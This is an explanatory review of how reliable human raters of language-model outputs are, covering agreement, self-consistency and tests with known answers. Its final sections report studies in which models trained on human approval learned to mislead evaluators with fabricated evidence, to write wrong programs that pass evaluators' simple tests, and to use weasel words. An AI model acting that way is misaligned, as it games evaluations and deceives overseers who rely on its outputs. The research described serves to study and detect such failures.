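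Agreement can also be close to chance, as it was for fiction by strong models in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories, each pair written from the same prompt by two models such as GPT-5 and GPT-4o. They chose the better story overall and on five qualities, including empathy and narrative complexity, with no ties allowed. Averaged over the six questions, two readers agreed 53.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices, and alpha was 0.07.

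Agreement on other tasks falls between these extremes. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people rate each of about 30,700 dialogue turns, most of them written by models. The raters judged how closely a turn matched a professional scriptwriter's version and whether it was a reasonable thing to say. Their mean kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns.

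In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had two separate groups of physicians mark medical answers by 11 models against 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, which gave 82,500 pairs of marks. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which treats one group's marks as predictions of the other's, scores "met" and "not met" separately, and averages the two scores. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, depending on which model wrote the answers.

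Agreement can also depend on which quality the raters are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated the emotional support that models offered. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing, although the last figure is uncertain because the sample was small (range 0.04 to 0.64).

| Task | Raters of each output | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a tiny model's short answers (Tiwari) | 9 annotators | mean correlation 0.97 |
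| Marking medical answers against criteria (Zheng and colleagues) | 2 groups of physicians | macro-F1 0.71 to 0.84 |
| Rating emotional support (*What Users Cannot See*) | 2 experts | weighted kappa 0.40 to 0.80 |
| Comparing professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 3 professionals | 71%, with half credit for ties |
| Comparing model answers (Casu and colleagues) | 5 annotators | alpha 0.47 |
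| Rating turns of dialogue (Subasic and colleagues) | 5 annotators | mean kappa 0.33 |
| Comparing short stories (*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*) | 7 students | alpha 0.07 |

### Why these figures cannot be ranked

The table reports agreement as raw percentages, chance-corrected coefficients and correlations, so its rows are not all directly comparable. Converting one row to the measure used in another shows how much this matters.

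Casu and colleagues calculated alpha by coding each verdict as the name of the preferred model, or as a tie. Ties made up 23% of verdicts, so if the six models won equally often, two random labels would match about 15% of the time. An alpha of 0.47 then means that two annotators gave the same verdict about 55% of the time. Giving half credit for ties, as GDPval does, raises this to about 69%, almost the same as the professionals' 71%.

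But each pair of answers came from only two of the six models, so an annotator had three possible verdicts rather than seven. If the labels are "first answer", "second answer" and "tie", chance agreement rises to about 35%. Casu and colleagues also used these labels to compare each annotator with the other four, and the weighted kappa averaged 0.34. A researcher could describe the same annotators' agreement as 69%, 0.47 or 0.34.

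Agreement also depends on how much the outputs differ, as does the ceiling on a correlation. In an earlier study, readers rated stories by people and by the models of 2023, many of them weak, and the average of five readers had a reliability of 0.60. The students who compared stories used the same scale, but both stories in each pair came from strong models, and the corresponding reliability was about 0.27. The two studies had different readers, so the stories may not explain the whole drop, but smaller differences between the stories would have lowered agreement even among the same readers.

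GDPval shows a similar pattern. Experts agreed most about the least capable models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's and was rarely judged better. Part of this higher agreement is due to chance, because raters agree by chance more often when most verdicts go the same way. Patwardhan and colleagues reported no chance-corrected figure. They considered kappa and alpha less suitable for scores with a halfway value, although weighted kappa and ordinal alpha exist for such scores.

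In *ClinConsensus*, physicians agreed least about answers that were broadly plausible but left important things implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Agreement was low (macro-F1 under 0.6) on about 6% to 28% of cases, depending on the model. Different physicians marked different models, which may explain some of this variation. Still, raters have more room to differ over a vague answer than a clearly wrong one, so agreement will probably fall as models make fewer obvious mistakes, even if the raters are just as good.

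For the same reason, agreement rates from early research on human feedback are now mostly of historical interest. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a rate of over 80% between people who compared chatbot answers for MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark. The best-known preference datasets of 2022 contain either one annotator's label or a single merged label for each example, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), so nobody can calculate agreement from them.

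### Where physicians' disagreements come from

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the sources of disagreement in HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians mark whether a model's response to a medical conversation meets a written criterion. They analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one of 34 criteria. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

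The researchers fitted a mixed model, a regression that estimates how far each physician's and each criterion's pass rate is from the average. Physician identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the marks and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was residual, meaning that neither factor explained it.

In terms of pass rates, a physician one standard deviation stricter than average passes about 7 percentage points fewer cases, and a criterion one standard deviation harder than average has a pass rate about 17 points lower. Since level noise is so small, removing harsh and lenient physicians would reduce disagreement very little. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

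The 81.8% residual can include differences between cases as well as disagreement between physicians, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case itself. If every physician can see that one response meets a criterion and another does not, that difference still ends up in the residual. Borgohain and Mariathas nevertheless equate the residual with pattern noise plus occasion noise.

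The published totals allow a rough split of the variance. If two physicians each passed 77% of cases at random, they would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35.4%, of them. The actual physicians disagreed on 22.5%, which is 63.5% of the random figure and corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36. So roughly 63.5% of the variance lies between physicians judging the same case, and the other 36.5% between cases. Subtracting the published shares for physicians and criteria gives the following estimate.

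| Source of variation in the marks | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some criteria are harder to meet than others | 16% |
| Responses differ in ways that physicians agree on | about 21% |
| Some physicians are stricter than others | 2% |
| Physicians disagree about the particular case, or are inconsistent | about 61% |

About a quarter of the residual is therefore agreement about real differences between responses. The calculation assumes two graders per case, which is true of 94% of cases.

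The 61% is also hard to interpret because only two physicians graded each case. When they disagree, there is no majority, and it is unclear how a larger group would vote. If the medical profession were evenly divided on 45% of the cases and unanimous on the rest, two graders would disagree on 22.5% of cases. They would disagree about as often if 13% of physicians dissented on every case. An even division would mean that many cases have no single accepted mark, while scattered dissent could consist of slips that a larger panel would outvote. No physician marked the same case twice either, so a lasting difference of opinion cannot be told apart from a momentary lapse.

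Almost nothing that Borgohain and Mariathas measured predicted which cases physicians would disagree on. The criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the statistical model. Disagreement did not differ reliably between medical specialties, and software that used the full text of each case predicted it no better than chance. Physicians agreed more on clearly good or bad responses than on borderline ones, but part of that pattern follows mathematically from the researchers' use of the physicians' own pass rate to measure quality.

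The most useful clue came from a subset of 8,526 cases in which physicians had separately classified the uncertainty in each prompt. Some prompts lacked context or were ambiguously worded, which more information could fix, while others raised questions that medicine has not settled.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| Medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
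| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

An odds ratio of 2.55 means that the odds of a split were about two and a half times as high as for prompts without uncertainty. This is likely because physicians fill gaps with different assumptions. If a parent asks about a child's fever without giving the child's age, one physician may picture a newborn and fail a response that does not urge immediate care, while another pictures a ten-year-old and passes it. When the evidence on a treatment is unsettled, however, physicians can all know this and expect a good response to acknowledge it.

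The comparison is between different prompts, so something else about the prompts with missing context may contribute to the disagreement. A better test would add the missing details to half the copies of each prompt and check whether disagreement fell. The categories also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the confidence interval for medical ambiguity runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a small effect is possible. Supplying the missing context is a sensible way to improve a benchmark, but most of the disagreement would probably remain.

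### Error to remove or difference to keep

How evaluators should handle the remaining disagreement depends on what they think causes it. One view is that every output has a correct label and that a rater who dissents is wrong. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes this as the long-dominant assumption in machine learning and notes that "disagreement removal" is widespread.

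This view is strongest where the question has a factual answer. If one physician marks that a response recommends calling an ambulance and another marks that it does not, one of them has misread it. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists ordinary causes of such errors, including misunderstood instructions, inattention and fatigue. An evaluator who keeps these labels as part of a distribution will reward a model for predicting how often people make such errors. HealthBench also supports this view. Disagreements were no more common where physicians had identified an open medical question, though they should have been if such questions were the main cause.

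The opposing view is that many outputs have several valid labels. Its supporters call the resulting spread human label variation and want datasets to preserve it, for example as "60% prefer A, 40% prefer B". Their strongest evidence comes from preference data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that such disagreements arose over the format of an answer, matters of taste, and when and how a model should refuse a request. The researchers inferred these causes by reading the examples, so the annotators might have given other reasons.

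One user may want a brief answer and another a thorough one, and neither is wrong. Taking the majority label discards the smaller group's preference. It also treats an answer that everyone slightly prefers the same as one that 51% of people love and 49% hate. A developer who trains a model on such labels cannot tell from them that the second answer would alienate nearly half the users.

The short stories look like a clear example of legitimate difference, and *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* argues that they are. One student preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in only 37%. Sixty coin flips would almost never come up 80% heads, so at least one student had a definite preference. The students also seemed to weigh the five qualities differently, and for six of the seven students, the overall choice matched the choice on at least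 one quality far more often than chance would explain.

The rest of the evidence is weaker than it looks. A student who picked a favourite and then ticked the same story for every quality would also appear consistent. The researchers point out that all seven readers agreed on three of the pairs, but seven people choosing at random would all agree on about one pair in 60, so three is not many. The researchers also checked how long the students took and whether the results depended on any one student. These checks make carelessness less likely, but having the students judge the same pair twice would have been a more direct test, and this was not done.

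*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses data that come closer to separating the two explanations. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label. Two months later, they reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

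Chew and colleagues defined an error in two ways. When an error meant departing from the consensus, its odds were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. When it meant a label that the annotator later rejected, its odds were lower on ambiguous items (odds ratio 0.68). This favours the view that annotators legitimately differ on ambiguous items, although the result is partly circular, because the researchers used the same annotations to decide which items were ambiguous.

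They also propose testing whether a whole task has one standard or several by measuring how often each annotator accepts another's labels. If acceptance depends mainly on the item, some items are hard for everyone and a single standard is plausible. If it depends mainly on who is reviewing whom, the annotators probably fall into groups that interpret the task differently.

But consistency alone does not make a judgement legitimate. Someone who has misunderstood the instructions will misapply them the same way every time and may defend the result two months later. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns that causes of disagreement can interact, as when an ambiguous sentence leads different groups of people to different readings. To tell errors from differences in values or taste, researchers need to change what raters are given and see whether they still disagree. They can clarify the instructions,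 supply missing facts and show each rater the passage the other relied on. Raters who were mistaken should then change their labels, while those with different values or tastes should not. A larger panel would show how many people hold each view, and repeated judgements would reveal careless mistakes.

Few datasets include such tests, so the safest policy is to publish every rater's label, because nobody can recover individual labels from a majority. Evaluators can then use a single answer for questions of fact and a distribution of labels for questions of taste within the same benchmark.

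### What agreement cannot show

Even a complete set of labels may not show why raters disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders in 14 studies. When two people agreed on a text, models usually agreed with a third person too, but when the two disagreed, the models' agreement with the third fell sharply. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement between models and people comes from ambiguous texts or instructions rather than errors peculiar to the models. But agreement rates would look much the same if the texts were difficult, with one right answer that many people and models miss.

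Agreement within a panel also doesn't show that other people would agree. The seven students who read the stories attended one university, and an alpha of 0.9 among them would have been little evidence of how older readers or readers in other countries would judge the stories. Recruiting similar people is an easy way to raise agreement, but it makes the standard less representative of the model's users.

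*Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) argues that researchers in education rely too heavily on inter-rater reliability and should also judge annotations by their impact. For a tutoring system, that could mean testing whether pupils learn more when the tutor gives the kind of explanation raters marked as good. GDPval would benefit from a similar check, because its experts looked at formatting and style as well as accuracy, so two of them could agree that a polished slide deck was good even though it contained a wrong figure.

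## Whether the same rater repeats a judgement

Two raters may disagree about an answer because they want different things from it. Giving one rater the same answer twice rules that out. If the two marks differ, the rater probably had a lapse of attention, found it a close call, changed their mind, or had no real opinion. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes this method as using annotators as the experts who check their own work. It is most useful for matters of taste, such as a favourite ice cream, because each rater should give the same answer twice even though, as *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues, nobody expects different raters to agree.

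Evaluators rarely ask the same rater to judge an item twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Many of the other papers involved no annotation, but 56 is still very few. Most of the 56 repeated items within a single session, when raters may remember their first answers. Two varied the time between judgements, and in both, raters contradicted themselves more as it grew longer. According to *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), researchers who collect people's moral views for AI also ask each question only once, so they cannot tell whether the answer would be different on another day.

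Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own test, in which sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 short texts for each of four tasks, such as spotting offensive language, and labelled them again two weeks later. Workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while two different workers agreed 66.7% of the time. Workers therefore disagreed with themselves about three quarters as often as they disagreed with one another (25.8% against 33.3%). A model that reproduced a worker's first labels would score only 74% against the same worker's labels from two weeks later.

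The researchers chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so the texts were harder than average. The inconsistency wasn't limited to a few careless workers, since even the most consistent worker repeated only 81.5% of labels. The least consistent repeated 67.5%.

### Ratings without an opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings do not record a preference at all. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on what raters prefer, so it assumes that raters have preferences.

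In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers correlated so weakly that many respondents seemed to have had no view. Researchers call answers given without a view non-attitudes. People give them to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes a great deal when a survey offers "don't know" as an option.

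The psychologist Paul Slovic studied constructed preferences, which people form when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. They can therefore choose A over B and then rate B higher, or react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". A constructed preference gives some information about what a person cares about, but it may change with the wording or the occasion.

Ghafouri and colleagues added two more categories, measurement artefacts and genuine preferences. They applied all four to 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to the same reply.

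| Category | What the rating reflects | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only the need to enter a score | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made up on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion about the task, or a reply the rater did not read | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 | 4 |
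| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | 1 |

They would drop or discount non-attitudes, treat constructed preferences with caution, fix the task where it causes artefacts, and train models on the genuine preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues checked how consistently people rated replies in PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. For the dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to replies to similar prompts, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. Of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in 44 of those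 the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical.

Their second dataset was PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each person's ratings of prompts with similar meanings. They considered three pairs of prompts equivalent, and in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons for those pairs, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels.

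Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

### Testing the PRISM and PluriHarms figures

The 44 cases show that some people gave very different scores to the same words, but not how often this happens, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the cases for being inconsistent. The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of these contradictions, not of all ratings, and the researchers acknowledge that the cases cannot show how common non-attitudes are. The greeting alone could account for three of the 44 cases, because three different scores make three pairs.

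Many of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent are not contradictions. The prompts were identical in 135 pairs, but the replies were also identical in only 65 of those. The other 70 pairs had different replies to the same prompt, and raters are supposed to score those differently if one is better.

Ghafouri and colleagues also state that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9%. It fits better with the 54.9% inconsistency rate in their appendix, where the same similarity threshold gives 43,933 pairs. Most of these pairs are probably different models' replies to the same opening prompt, since PRISM has 8,011 conversations and four replies to each opening prompt would make up to 48,066 such pairs. If so, the 56.4% mainly measures how often people thought one model's reply was better than another's.

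It is also unclear whether participants rated the two copies in each of the 44 pairs at different times, as the researchers assume. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two replies at once, both from the same model, and a model can easily give the same reply twice to a simple message. One of the 44 cases is a reply to thanks for some investment advice, rated 100 and 50. It looks like it came from the middle of a conversation, so the participant may well have seen both copies side by side. If so, the gap is better evidence of inattention, or of a quirk in how people used the sliders, than of a changed opinion. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which may be the slider's starting position.

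If the raters were not paying attention, these cases would be measurement artefacts rather than non-attitudes, and no one can tell the two apart from the scores alone. The researchers decided partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They treat this pattern as support for their categories, but it largely results from their having used the content to assign those categories.

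The main question about PluriHarms is whether its "equivalent" prompts were equivalent. One of the reactor prompts mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown. Raters scored the alarm prompt 15 points higher on average, so as a group they saw a difference. In the second pair, one prompt asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the other leaves out that phrase and asks for detailed steps. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a similar safety phrase in another pair, about self-injury, as a real difference.

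About 22% to 24% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart on these two pairs. On the third pair, two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% did, but the scores averaged 6, which left little room for them to differ. Some of the 16.7% therefore reflects a reasonable response to wording, but a gap of 100 points between the two reactor prompts does not.

### Why harsh raters can look consistent

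The 18.6% figure depends on a measure of consistency that does not use repeated judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance of the same rater's scores for random sets of prompts. A ratio near 0 means the rater gave similar scores throughout a theme, and a ratio of 1 means the scores varied as much as they would in a random set.

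But prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, and a careful rater should score them differently. Suppose two people rate five prompts about weapons and five harmless ones, and both score every harmless prompt 5. A strict rater scores the weapons prompts 95, 95, 100, 100 and 100, while a more discriminating rater scores them 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. The ratio is about 0.003 for the strict rater and 0.7 for the other, so the second rater seems much less consistent, but might give exactly the same scores if asked again.

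The example also shows how the scale's upper limit could produce part of the link between consistency and harshness. Someone who thinks most weapons prompts are terrible will rate most of them near the maximum of 100, so those scores vary little. Dividing by the rater's overall variance does not remove the problem, because the harmless prompts keep that variance high. Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's ratio and average harm rating, and conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive. To find out how much of this correlation is due to the scale, they would need to give the same prompts to the same people again.

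The reversed verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt's harm was above 50. Using only the consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11% of them, and the reported 18.6% appears to be the two counts added together. Some close votes also flip by chance when panels are small, so a random half of the raters would be a useful comparison. The consistent half was 13 points harsher, so using only those raters would be expected to move some prompts above 50, but this does not make their verdicts more accurate.

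### Studies that planned their repeats

Most other researchers who repeated items in their studies found fewer large changes in judgement. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate the similarity of pairs of model replies on a five-point scale. Each person rated three pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the two replies in reverse order. For overall similarity, 16 of the 24 repeated ratings were identical to the originals, compared with 18 for form and 19 for meaning. No rating moved by more than one point.

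One point on a five-point scale is equivalent to 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, though. By the 15-point threshold that Ghafouri and colleagues used, the eight changed ratings of overall similarity would count as inconsistent, which is a third of the 24 repeats. No rating changed by anything like a move from 10 to 100, but if such changes are rare, they could easily be absent from a sample this small. People may also have remembered some of their answers because the delay was short.

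In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024) had one annotator sort 339 news texts into 17 topics, and again later without seeing the first labels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.796, which means about one label in five changed, because chance agreement is only about 6% with 17 topics in roughly equal numbers. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) reports slightly higher consistency, averaging 86% to 91%, when a small team labelled toxic posts, but it compared similar posts rather than identical ones.

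The largest of these studies is *Moral Change or Noise?* by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025). They asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order each time. Depending on the choice, people departed from their own most common answer about 6% to 20% of the time. Someone who answered by coin flip six times would depart from their most common answer about 34% of the time, so the rate for the harder choices was more than half what random answers would produce.

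| Study | What people judged | Time between judgements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Similarity of two replies | At least 12 items | Same score in 67% to 79% of repeats |
| Kuzman and Ljubešić | Topic of a news text | A second round of labelling | Alpha 0.80 |
| Keswani and colleagues | Which patient should get a kidney | Within a session and up to two weeks | 6% to 20% of answers off the person's usual choice |
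| Abercrombie and colleagues | Labels for disputed texts | Two weeks | Same label in 74% of repeats |

### What makes a judgement repeatable

Conflict between considerations is the best-supported explanation for unstable answers, because Keswani and colleagues varied the amount of conflict while keeping the people and the task the same. In the most stable choices, seven of eight facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. Answers changed more when the facts were evenly divided, for example when one patient had more children and the other would gain more years of life. A rater who weighs a reply's accuracy against its tone faces the same kind of choice.

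A clearly defined scale probably also helps raters repeat their judgements. Qiu and colleagues described all five points in writing and gave worked examples, and Kuzman and Ljubešić described each topic. PRISM gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good, because it was meant to collect people's own views. But its scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" doesn't suit a greeting well. "Hi there! How can I help you today?" could be a 50 because it is unremarkable or a 100 because there is nothing wrong with it. A rater who switches between those readings will change their score without changing their opinion of the reply. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a numerical scale adds some noise within each person's ratings.

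Fine scales also show small changes that coarse ones miss. Someone who moves from 62 to 78 on a slider might choose 4 out of 5 both times on a five-point scale. But near the boundary between two points on a coarse scale, a tiny change of opinion moves the answer by a whole point.

Even an expert with a clear set of labels can be inconsistent when a task leaves much to interpretation. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports on one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven functions, such as "negotiation" or "return". The expert, who had invented the scheme, repeated the task after intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where episodes began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. In two of the myths, the expert often used the same function one step earlier or later, so the low kappa partly reflects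 shifts in position. The long intervals may have lowered both figures, but they cannot explain why the functions were less stable than the boundaries.

### When a changed answer is not a mistake

People can also have good reasons to change their answers. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or perhaps because they had worked out what mattered most to them. Their early answers are the better standard if they were tired, but their later ones are better if they had thought it through. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

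Consistent raters may also interpret the same question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another takes it to mean "comforting", both can give steady ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that no consistency check can detect the difference.

Comparing how often raters repeat their own answers with how often they agree with one another might still help to explain disagreements. Abercrombie and colleagues propose that items on which raters differ but stick to their own answers are probably subjective, while items on which they also contradict themselves are probably ambiguous or difficult. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, judgements of meaning fit the first description, since people repeated their own answers most often on these but agreed with one another least (alpha 0.33). However, when Abercrombie and colleagues tested the idea, their measures did not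 match two experts' opinions of which items were subjective or ambiguous. The test was weak, because the experts barely agreed with each other on three of the four tasks.

Repeating some items is cheap enough for most evaluations. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to rank the other raters by consistency. A rater who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats has a consistency of 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

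## Tests in which the correct answer is known

Raters can be consistent and agree with each other but still be wrong, so researchers also test them on outputs whose correctness is already known. Researchers can plant an error in sound work, or use questions with checkable answers, such as programming problems that come with a full set of tests. They then record which outputs the raters accept.

The test should measure both the share of wrong outputs that raters accept and the share of correct outputs they reject. Overall accuracy can hide these error rates, because a rater who accepts everything has high overall accuracy when most outputs are correct. An evaluator also needs both rates to correct a model's score for the raters' mistakes.

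Raters may accept a wrong output because they lack the knowledge to spot the error, lack the time to look for it, or see the output presented in a way that hides it. The first problem calls for a more specialised rater, the second for a longer deadline, and the third for a plainer presentation. Few experiments change one of these factors while holding the others constant, which is necessary to show which one is responsible.

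### Assertive wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some outputs they added a hidden instruction to write assertively, and for others one to write cautiously and with uncertainty. Crowdworkers checked the outputs for errors. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 to estimate the true error rates.

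| Tone | Outputs in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive outputs, but the crowdworkers found the fewest there. Ranking the three styles by the crowdworkers' error counts would have reversed the correct order.

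Lack of time probably explains much of the gap. Hosking and colleagues asked workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them 60 pence for each pair of outputs. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error. The researchers also used the most common label for each output, so several workers who hadn't looked up a fact could outvote one who had.

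The pay was the same for every tone, so time pressure alone doesn't explain why the gap widened. Assertive wording probably widened it, but the instruction changed more than the wording. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, so their errors may also have been of a different kind. The researchers' own figures are based on few outputs (the percentages are consistent with 14 errors in 57 assertive outputs and 6 in 48 cautious ones), and the researchers knew what they were testing. A cleaner experiment would keep each false claim the same and change only the tone of the sentence around it.

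Raters' general impressions also affected their judgement of facts. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired responses with the wrong prompts. Crowdworkers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them. Changing the prompt cannot make a true statement false.

### Training a model on approval

Such weaknesses matter more when a developer trains a model on raters' approval, because the model can learn to exploit them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's outputs from before and after this kind of training, without telling them which was which.

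On the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct. They had the text and the model's argument for its chosen answer. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once on people's judgements of similar arguments and once on general preferences between chatbot answers.

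| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting. The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

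The evaluators were limited mainly by time. Small groups of people with no time limit wrote the answer key, so the questions required patience rather than special knowledge. With three minutes, evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the model was trained, when guessing would have made them wrong 50% of the time. They made more errors after it was trained, but the time limit was the same, so the extra errors must come from what the model wrote. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently, and evaluators found its fabricated evidence more convincing.

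Wen and colleagues trained the programming model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that students wrote only two or three simple tests per program. After training, some of its wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. Its code was also harder to read, which made the students rely more on their tests.

Later work has qualified the claim about training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code had cut the texts so short that the model could not have answered 86% to 88% of the reading questions. The software that scored its arguments during training was not given the text. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one reading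 setting with full texts and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

The original researchers reply, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that they withheld the text on purpose to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. Even if that was the intention, the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. But it is good evidence about raters, because the evaluators did have the text and still accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers.

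*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that a model's ratings rose after training on human feedback, with evaluators giving more than 80% of its answers the top rating. The model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. These results do not show how often a particular rater was fooled.

### Confident programmers

Programmers make similar mistakes even without a model trained to exploit them. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are statements in code about how a program should behave. The programmers correctly identified 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit.

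Raters like these would be a poor standard for comparing models, because they accept 74% of correct outputs and 51% of wrong ones. If one model is right 90% of the time and another 50%, the raters' acceptance rates for the two would differ by only about nine percentage points.

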